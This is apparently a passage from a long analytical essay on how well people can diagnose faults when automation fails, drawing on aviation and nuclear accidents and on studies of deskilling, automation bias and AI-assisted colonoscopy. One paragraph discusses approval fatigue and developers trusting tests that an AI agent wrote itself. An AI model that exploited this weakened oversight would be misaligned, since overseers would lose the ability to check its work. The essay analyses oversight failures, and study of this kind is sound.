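The BEA attributed the accident partly to the crew's failure to diagnose the stall. Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue that systems, not individuals, lose situation awareness. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, they applied this argument to the accident, treating the crew, cockpit and aircraft as the system. They used the BEA's analysis and a translation of the cockpit recording to draw networks of the information in use during three phases of the accident, and listed what was missing from each.

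Between the disconnection and the captain's return, the pilots lacked information including the reason for the disconnection, the change of control mode and the stall. The pilot not flying also could not easily see what the other pilot was doing with the controls, because an A330 pilot steers with a small sidestick. The pilot flying did not tell the captain about holding the stick back the whole time until just over three and a half minutes after the disconnection.

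Salmon and colleagues sort the failed exchanges into four kinds:

- Absent: the captain left no instructions for crossing the stormy region ahead.
- Inappropriate: the probes sent false speeds to the computers.
- Incomplete: the copilots did not explain the sequence of events to the captain.
- Misunderstood: the crew did not act on the stall warning.

The false speeds came first, in an exchange that involved no person, so it is hard to argue that the accident began with the pilots' loss of awareness. But the networks add little new evidence about what happened, since the missing items are mostly information the BEA had already said the crew or the cockpit systems should have had. A third analyst, working separately, agreed with the first two on 91 per cent of the items in use and 75 per cent of the missing ones. This agreement shows that people can apply the method fairly consistently, but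 not that supplying a missing item would have saved the aircraft.

The two accounts agree on many remedies. Salmon and colleagues warn that investigations focused on individual awareness lead to retraining and reprisals, but the BEA also recommended changes to the equipment. It asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display, a visual stall warning, a message identifying the speed fault, and a flight director that would not conflict with the stall warning.

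The BEA and the distributed analysis differ mainly over training. The BEA wanted pilots to practise flying by hand and recovering from stalls at high altitude, and to face surprises in the simulator. The distributed analysis implies that money should go first to improving the exchange of information, by telling the crew why the autopilot disconnected, making each pilot's control movements visible to the other, and connecting the aircraft to air traffic control by satellite.

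Some of those exchanges would probably have helped less than others. A message about the speed fault might have led the crew to the procedure, but one of them had already mentioned the fault aloud after 11 seconds. The satellite connection had failed that night. When the BEA simulated a working one, an altitude-change message appeared at 2:10, but the warning that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude came at 2:17, nearly three minutes after the crash. Showing the control movements looks more useful, because the pilot not flying had noticed the climb and was already asking the other pilot to descend.

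The BEA accepts that simulators can't reproduce every way of losing the speed readings, and that pilots in training aren't surprised by a failure they know is coming. But setting a known pitch and thrust works whatever has blocked the probes, so pilots who had practised it at altitude could have used it before they understood the fault, whereas a new message covers only the faults its designers have listed. This would be a good reason to choose the training if an airline could afford only one of the two remedies.

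### One aircraft on two consecutive days

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. If the pilots reversed this with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

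In October 2018, two crews flew the same Lion Air 737 MAX on consecutive days with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes both flights in its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

On the first flight, the captain's control column began shaking at take-off, as it does to warn of a stall, and kept shaking until the end of the flight. The speed and altitude shown on the captain's side differed from those on the other side. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds, the crew raised it, and the cycle repeated. After several cycles, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used two switches to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, then turned it back on. The problem returned almost immediately, so the captain cut the power again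 and left it off. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

That was a good experiment. It showed that something powered through those switches was pushing the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, so the crew had no way to know it was the cause, but they could stop it without knowing that.

The crew may also have had help. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat had recognised the problem and told them to cut the power. This pilot had more attention to spare, with no controls to hold or checklist to read. Nobody can say whether the other two pilots would have found the answer in time on their own.

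The next crew met the same fault on the morning of 29 October, and nobody cut the power. The first officer asked an air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed, a sensible way to look for independent evidence. But the altitude on a controller's screen usually comes from the aircraft's own equipment, so it may not have been independent. Radar can measure ground speed without the aircraft's instruments, but ground speed differs from airspeed when there is a wind.

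At one point the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the automatic trimming stopped. After they retracted them, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. A crew that knew about MCAS could have recognised the pattern and extended the flaps again. This crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

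The first crew had found a remedy, but the second crew did not learn of it and had to start again the next day. After landing, the first captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), the written defect entry was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault. This is the kind of failed exchange that Salmon and colleagues look for.

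### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its safety assessment, Boeing had relied on pilots to deal with MCAS if it acted when it should not. Following guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the normal controls, and immediately trim away the extra force on the column. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would remember the runaway stabiliser procedure, which included cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

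Boeing tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But it left out the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS, so the column did not shake and the pilots got no alerts about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. They were therefore diagnosing a much easier fault than the one the Lion Air crews faced.

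The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. A test that leaves out the confusing symptoms provides little evidence of whether a crew can find the fault.

A second crash showed that the right diagnosis might not be enough. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA told 737 MAX pilots what symptoms to expect and instructed them to cut the power to the stabiliser and leave it off. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 met a similar sensor fault, discussed the cutoff switches and apparently cut the power. By then the stabiliser had moved, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorded data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before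 the crash. MCAS acted again, the aircraft dived and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column. The software now compares the sensors and detects the fault that the Lion Air crews had to find for themselves.

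### Qantas 72

Comparing sensors isn't always enough. The Airbus A330 has three units that measure its speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack, and its flight-control computers compare their readings. On 7 October 2008, one of the units on Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth started sending short spikes of false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack two minutes later by pushing the nose down.

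To guard against spikes, the computers ignored new data for 1.2 seconds after detecting one and used an earlier value instead. But if another spike was present when this period ended, they could accept it as real. The computers worked as programmed, but the program's designers had not noticed this gap. The investigators knew of no other case in which it had caused a pitch-down, in more than 28 million hours of flying by A330s and the closely related A340s.

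The crew could not have diagnosed this fault in flight, and no diagnosis could have prevented the first dive, which was over in seconds. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, which at first seemed to have no effect. Then the aircraft responded and the crew levelled it. A second, smaller dive followed a few minutes later. Fastened seat belts protected people better than the crew's expertise could have, but at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

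The crew's judgement mattered more afterwards, though they needed only to work out which instruments to believe and whether to land soon. The captain's display was unreliable and the cockpit was full of warnings, including false ones for both a stall and excessive speed. The captain doubted that display and flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. The crew thought the aircraft might dive again, so they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about an hour after the trouble began.

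### Three Mile Island

In some of these cases, people trusted the automation too much or could not stop it, but at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, operators stopped it when it was working correctly.

At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but its fuel still gave off heat. A relief valve that had opened to let out excess pressure stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

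About two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling system correctly started by itself and began pumping in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut off one of its pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

They did this because of the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. The tank normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it, which keeps the pressure steady. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, because without the cushion the pressure could change violently. The level was rising, so they concluded that the system contained too much water.

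The reactor's cooling system contained too little water. A valve at the top of the pressuriser had stuck open, and the pressure fell as steam and water escaped through it. The water around the reactor core began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser. The water level there therefore rose while the total amount of water in the system fell. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the fuel.

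The operators had evidence against their explanation that, taken together, indicated an open valve. If the system had been too full, its pressure should have been high, but it was low. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but they discounted this because the valve had been leaking before the accident. The tank that collected the escaping water had overflowed, but its gauges were on a panel behind the main controls.

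The operators also had much more time than any of the aircrews. More than an hour and a half passed before the water fell below the top of the fuel. After about two hours and twenty minutes, a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a second valve in the same pipe, and this stopped the leak. But the operators did not restore enough cooling until later, and about half the core melted. No one died, and the accident released little radiation.

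President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is strong evidence against trusting human diagnosis, because trained people with plenty of time and several useful instruments stopped a safe automatic response from working and didn't recognise their mistake for more than two hours.

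The commission also blamed the operators' training, the confusing control room, and the failure to pass on earlier experience. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was also running at only 9 per cent of full power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the fuel. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

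A rule that operators must never override a safety system would have prevented the worst of this accident. But the same rule, applied to MCAS, would have stopped the first Lion Air crew from cutting the power. Both sets of operators needed to know whether the automation was responding to the real state of the plant or aircraft, and they could not have learned that from a general rule.

### How the cases compare

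The crews and operators met the five requirements for diagnosis very unevenly:

| Case | Independent evidence | Knowledge | Up-to-date picture | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Pitch and thrust | Little practice at high altitude | Lost almost at once | Less than a minute before the stall | Full |
| Lion Air, first day | The other side's instruments; the trim wheel | Not told about MCAS | Good enough to spot the trimming | Enough, after they cut the power | Full |
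| Lion Air, second day | The same | The same gap | Incomplete | Minutes, spent countering MCAS | Full |
| Qantas 72 | Standby and right-hand instruments | No way to know of the software gap | Good | None before the first dive | Briefly ineffective |
| Three Mile Island | Pressure, pipe temperature, collecting tank | A misleading rule about water level | Wrong for over two hours | More than an hour and a half | Full |

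The operators in all five events had some independent evidence, so having it doesn't distinguish the good outcomes from the bad ones. Time doesn't either, since the operators who had the most time misread their plant for longest. The two crews that landed safely worked out what to disconnect or which instruments to believe, which was much easier than finding the underlying fault, and they did it without finding that fault. However, these are only five events, and investigators studied them because something had gone badly wrong.

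Accident records leave out most successful interventions. If the Lion Air aircraft had been repaired overnight, hardly anyone outside the airline would have heard of the first crew's experiment. When the BEA investigated Air France 447, it also studied 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The longest continuous loss lasted three minutes and twenty seconds. All 13 crews kept their aircraft within safe limits, and apart from five deliberate descents, the aircraft's altitude varied by only about a thousand feet.

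But four of these 13 crews did not identify the unreliable speeds, and the BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable speeds. Most had held the aircraft steady or descended, and the readings came back. Their success is better evidence that crews can fly calmly through such a fault than that they can diagnose it on their own.

The 13 flights also can't give a reliable failure rate. The BEA chose them because it had crew reports and recorded data for them, and it knew of several others without enough information to study. It left out one near miss for lack of a crew report. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots then pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded several times, and they responded by pushing the nose down so hard that anything loose in the cabin would have floated. The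 aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet, and the flight continued.

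## How the ability weakens when automation does the routine work

Investigators can establish that a crew failed to diagnose a fault, but not whether years of automation had made the crew worse at diagnosis, because nobody had tested the same people beforehand. Researchers have looked for this decline in simulators, laboratories and hospitals, and have found four different problems, all of which people tend to call deskilling.

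Suppose four operators, on different days, each fail to find the jammed float in the tank. The first controlled the level by hand for years but has forgotten how fast the tank fills. The second joined the plant after the controller was installed and never learned how fast it fills. The third knows the tank well but has spent the afternoon on other work and doesn't know that the valve has been opening since two o'clock. The fourth has noticed the wide-open valve and finds it odd, but assumes the controller is working correctly.

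| Problem | Cause | A comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill fades (deskilling) | Lack of practice | The operator's unaided score now and some years ago |
| Skill never forms | The automation did the work that would have taught it | Beginners who trained with the automation and beginners who trained without it |
| The picture is lost (the out-of-the-loop problem) | Watching the process, or ignoring it, instead of controlling it | The same fault with and without time to catch up first |
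| Judgement defers (automation bias) | Trust in the machine | The same case with and without the machine's answer |

The third operator could pass any exam on float gauges, so a low score in an emergency doesn't prove that someone has lost a skill. Gan and Gan likewise distinguish between an expert who has not followed the situation, a reviewer who defers to the aid, and a reviewer whose competence has declined. Few studies separate all three.

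### Airline pilots

Some skills last much longer than others without practice. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and work the controls had declined surprisingly little, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering the steps of a procedure and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

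Today's airline pilots fly hundreds of hours a year, but automation does most of the steering and navigating. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether the skills of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, had weakened. They used a full simulator at a NASA research centre. A copilot working for the researchers did routine jobs on request but never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution.

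The pilots first flew with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director, which showed them how to steer, and by hand without one. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off. Even so, during the arrival they went off course on one of 48 occasions without the aids. They missed an assigned altitude on five of 48 occasions without the aids and one of 48 on autopilot, a difference that chance could explain. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed more often with some of the automation on (12 of 32 occasions) than with it off (2 of 32).

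Next, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and automatically moves on to each new leg of the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it. They could work the equipment, and 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly. But only one pilot finished the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, three flew below the minimum altitude, and six took the wrong heading afterwards. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart.

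The last test came closest to measuring independent diagnosis. Without telling the pilots, the researchers switched off the system that reports instrument faults. Then they made one altimeter lag, skewed one heading indicator, and blocked the tubes that supply every airspeed display.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Visibly cross-checked | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
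| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeeds wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed nearly every fault and diagnosed 37 of the 48, which is better than summaries of this study usually suggest. They were less successful at diagnosing a fault before it did harm. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. Nearly everyone diagnosed the airspeed fault, which was similar to the one on Air France 447, but half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Fourteen of them lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Pilots who said their airline had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because the practice covers only a few familiar failures.

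Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. They found that the pilots were worse at navigating and diagnosing than at steering. We can only infer that the pilots had once been better, based on the training they remembered and on experiments like the one in 1971.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, but only 7 per cent when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they follow the automation's work closely, and lose them if they let it run. Another possibility is that weaker pilots are more easily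 distracted. The study's 16 participants and lack of random assignment make it impossible to distinguish between these explanations.

Steering skills may also weaken more than they appear to. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. This is compatible with the result from Casner and colleagues, who counted errors big enough to matter in operation, because a pilot can be too rusty to pass a licence test without making many of those errors.

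*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), the largest of these studies, also concerns steering. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy significantly better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. An operator's thirty years at a plant may therefore be a poor guide to their current ability.

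The paper's subtitle gives flight deck automation as the cause, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so they would get less landing practice than short-haul crews even in a cockpit with little automation. The pilots also weren't randomly assigned to long or short routes. The task was to follow a path accurately, so the results provide no evidence about whether recent practice also helps pilots find faults.

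### People who never learned

All 16 pilots in the 747 simulator had learned to navigate by beacons before they had a computer to do it. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring results on steering depend on this and might not hold for pilots whose training emphasized basic skills less.

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use terms from medical education to distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a learner fails to acquire an ability, and "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a faulty ability that passes for a real one. For example, an operator who has learned from an assistant program that a low reading always calls for more inflow would be mis-skilled, and would flood the tank while acting quickly and confidently.

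As evidence of mis-skilling, Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues. Medical students who saw misleading explanations written by AI diagnosed cases less accurately than students who saw no explanations, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. The experiment measured diagnosis and supports the claim that the explanations made it less accurate, but the students may simply have believed what they read. To show that the students had acquired a faulty skill, researchers would need to find them making the same mistakes later, on new cases without explanations.

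Learners are unlikely to notice the problem themselves. In a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues, 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients and took their histories without using AI, and between 95 and 98 per cent overestimated how well they had done. Other experiments that Tsim and colleagues cite found that as people relied more on AI, they caught fewer of its errors but remained just as confident.

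Testing whether AI help stops a skill from forming is easier than testing whether a skill fades, because the experiment can take hours instead of years. The results so far are mixed. Practising with GPT-4 lowered the mathematics pupils' scores in their later exam, but the adviser made no measurable difference to the Othello novices.

In 2026, Shen and Tamkin published an experiment on people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Gan and Gan, it showed that AI help can affect what people learn, and that the outcome depended on how they worked with the AI. So a manager can't fully judge what trainees are learning from the hours they spend with an AI tool alone. Gan and Gan add that the experiment studied people forming a skill. It does not show how fast an experienced programmer's ability to check code would decline.

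A few much-quoted results measure memory of a piece of work rather than the skill of doing it. In a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. After the first session, 83 per cent of the model users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues consider the study suggestive at most, because it was small and other researchers have published a list of problems with its analysis and reporting. Even if the figure is right, it is not very surprising that people remember little of a text they did not compose, and the figure does not show whether they could have spotted a bad argument in it.

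### Losing track of what is happening

An operator can lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is currently happening, in an afternoon without losing any skill. Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people with automation were passively taking in information instead of working things out. How much control they had kept made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris measured how long people took to decide, so the experiment shows a delay in taking over, which can be fatal in a tightly coupled process, but doesn't show that people failed to diagnose the fault.

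A 2014 analysis combined 18 experiments that had compared different amounts of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, some of whom carried out the analysis, summarise it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

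The amount of automation was more strongly linked to routine performance than to performance after a breakdown. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlations were 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, which only nine of the experiments had measured. The trade-off was sharper in experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. At the tank, this is roughly the difference between a screen that shows the inflow beside the level and an assistant program that recommends opening the valve.

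Most of the 18 experiments tested students. People who have only just learned a task have no long-standing skill to lose, so deskilling is unlikely to explain the poor performance after breakdowns. The results are better evidence that people had lost track of the situation or relied too much on the automation. Professionals might also react differently from students.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with different amounts of automation. The crews' situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. They advised designers to be cautious about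 applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment, a computer system that helped the crews through their procedures, never failed. The fault was a valve in the plant that did not close, and they point out that working automation might well make such a fault easier to manage. In the tank example, this would be similar to a pipe leaking while the controller, sensor and screen all worked. The experiment is a fair test of how well people and automation perform together, but it does not test how well a person manages without the automation.

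Wickens and colleagues have other objections. The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. Finally, they think Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the operators' own ratings, which did suggest more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased. This objection is less convincing because Endsley found that such ratings are a poor guide to people's actual awareness.

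The crews' results are still good evidence against the idea that automation weakens operators' skills no matter what it does. The best evidence of a trade-off when the automation itself goes wrong comes mainly from studies of students, not crews.

### Going along with the machine

Someone who knows the process and has followed it closely may still defer to a machine that is wrong. This automation bias takes two forms. An operator at the tank might open the valve because the assistant program recommends it, or might not check it because no alarm has sounded. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Gan and Gan cite, found both forms in experts as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions had prevented them.

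Experiments on automation bias support causal claims more easily than studies of lost skill do, because researchers can vary the advice and keep everything else the same. The radiologists whose accuracy fell sharply when they saw wrong suggestions had presumably not lost their skill at reading mammograms between one case and the next. The experiment measured a kind of diagnosis in the presence of bad advice, but not the radiologists' unaided ability, which may have been excellent.

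This makes automation bias easy to miss in a test of human reserve. Operators might pass the test with the assistant program switched off, then misdiagnose a fault on a shift when the program indicates that the level is low.

AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction, give people more occasions to defer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are permitting because an agent asks for permission so often. They cite interviews in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it had passed its automated tests. These shortcuts are practical, since nobody could read everything a fast agent produces. But if the agent also wrote the tests, the same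 misunderstanding could affect both, and the developer would be relying on one source, as the Buncefield supervisors were.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could get worse. Developers commonly train models on people's feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that people should have stopped.

They argue for a position in their paper and report no new experiment. Their evidence for automation bias is strong because it rests on decades of research into other machines. Their evidence that long use of AI wears down the skills needed to oversee it is weaker. It comes partly from early studies, such as the essay-writing experiment, and partly from a study of doctors in Poland.

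### The disputed evidence from colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 examinations from the three months or so before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after.

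Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of examinations on days without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The study did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, so any other change that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would make adenomas less common, but more of them were men, and men have adenomas more often. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. A change in workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed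 the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors working faster might have missed more adenomas, but the study had no record of how long they spent looking.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a higher rate than on days without it but lower than before the AI arrived. After adjustment, the drop from the earlier rate could be due to chance. If it is real, either the AI did not make up for what the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

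Margondai and colleagues report another objection, that the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or significantly fewer advanced adenomas, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a change of almost half in either direction.

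A more serious weakness is that five of the nineteen doctors, all women, account for roughly two thirds of the missing detections. They had found adenomas in 37.5 per cent of examinations, and this fell to 22.4 per cent. The fourteen men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that chance could explain. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway.

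Even if the AI did cause the fall, deskilling through lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still worked without AI about half the time, and because they saw many more patients in the second period, they did nearly as many unaided examinations as in the first. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades.

More plausibly, the doctors changed how they looked at the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors moved their eyes less over the bowel wall when an AI was marking growths. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, infer that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. A doctor who kept this habit when working without AI would still not search systematically.

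van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". With an AI watching for growths, doctors might reasonably spend less effort on that and more on examining awkward corners of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This is the argument for dividing up knowledge that supporters of the joint cognitive system make, and van de Sande and colleagues accept its usual condition. They think reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution does not preserve the abilities it will need if the AI is absent or misleading.

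In a longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 examinations of matched patients. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that the doctors' detection rate without AI did not get worse after the centre introduced it. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients improved, even when the AI was off. Those with lower rates neither improved nor declined. The study was observational, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

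The 19 doctors in the Polish study had all been practising for at least eight years, so the editorial can't be right to suggest that the fall occurred especially among less experienced doctors. Neither study provides much evidence about beginners, who might never acquire the skill.

If lack of practice were eroding the skill, three years should do more damage than three months. Okumura's result is therefore stronger evidence against gradual deskilling than the Polish result is for it, although doctors who use the AI only some of the time still get practice without it. In reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. In September 2026, Gan and Gan still considered that study the closest available evidence on unaided checking after routine use of AI.

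Both studies measured detection, which is only the first step of a diagnosis. A doctor who overlooks a growth is like an operator who doesn't notice that the level reading has gone flat. Neither study tested what the doctors could work out once they had noticed a problem.

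## How much human ability must be held in reserve

Human reserve is people's ability to diagnose faults without help at the moment the automation fails. How much of it a plant needs depends on what else can catch a fault, so people whose skills have weakened may still be skilled enough. To work out the amount, managers have to know which faults the automation misses and whether a person would miss the same ones.

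### Faults that both miss

Suppose the tank has an automatic alarm that misses 1 in 1,000 faults and an operator who misses 1 in 10. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that the pair misses 1 in 10,000. But the second number should be the operator's miss rate on the faults that got past the alarm:

chance that both miss = automation's miss rate × person's miss rate on the faults the automation missed

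If the alarm misses 1 in 1,000 faults and the operator misses 9 in 10 of those, together they miss 9 in 10,000. The operator then catches only a tenth of the faults the alarm misses.

An ordinary test of the operator would not reveal this. Out of 10,000 faults, the operator misses about 1,000 and the alarm misses ten. The operator's total is almost the same whether the operator misses one of those ten or nine of them.

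Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the same chance using ρ, the correlation between the two parties' errors. If a is the automation's miss rate and p is the person's:

chance that both miss = ap + ρ√(a(1 − a) × p(1 − p))

In the tank example, a correlation of about 0.08, which would look negligible in most studies, is enough to multiply the joint misses by nine. The miss rates are so unequal that even an operator who missed every fault the alarm missed would produce a correlation of only about 0.095.

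A person and a machine can make correlated errors even when they work separately, because some cases are hard for both. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this for programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. They write the chance of a joint miss as the product of the two average miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. The covariance can also be negative, so a program that is mediocre overall but good at finding the cancers people overlook could be very useful.

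Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, measured the overlap for one such program. Twenty film readers saw 60 cases with the program's marks, and 19 other readers saw the same cases without them. Half the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the program had missed.

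| What the program did with the cancer | Caught by readers without the program | Caught by readers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Put marks only in the wrong places | 66% | 53% |
| Put no marks on the film | 46% | 21% |

Readers in the middle column never saw the marks, so the fall from 90 to 46 per cent comes from cancers that were hard for both people and the program. The further fall to 21 per cent suggests that readers who used the program took a lack of marks as reassurance. Readers were not assigned to the two groups at random, and six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. The gap remains when those six are left out, with 54 per cent detected without the program and 33 per cent with it.

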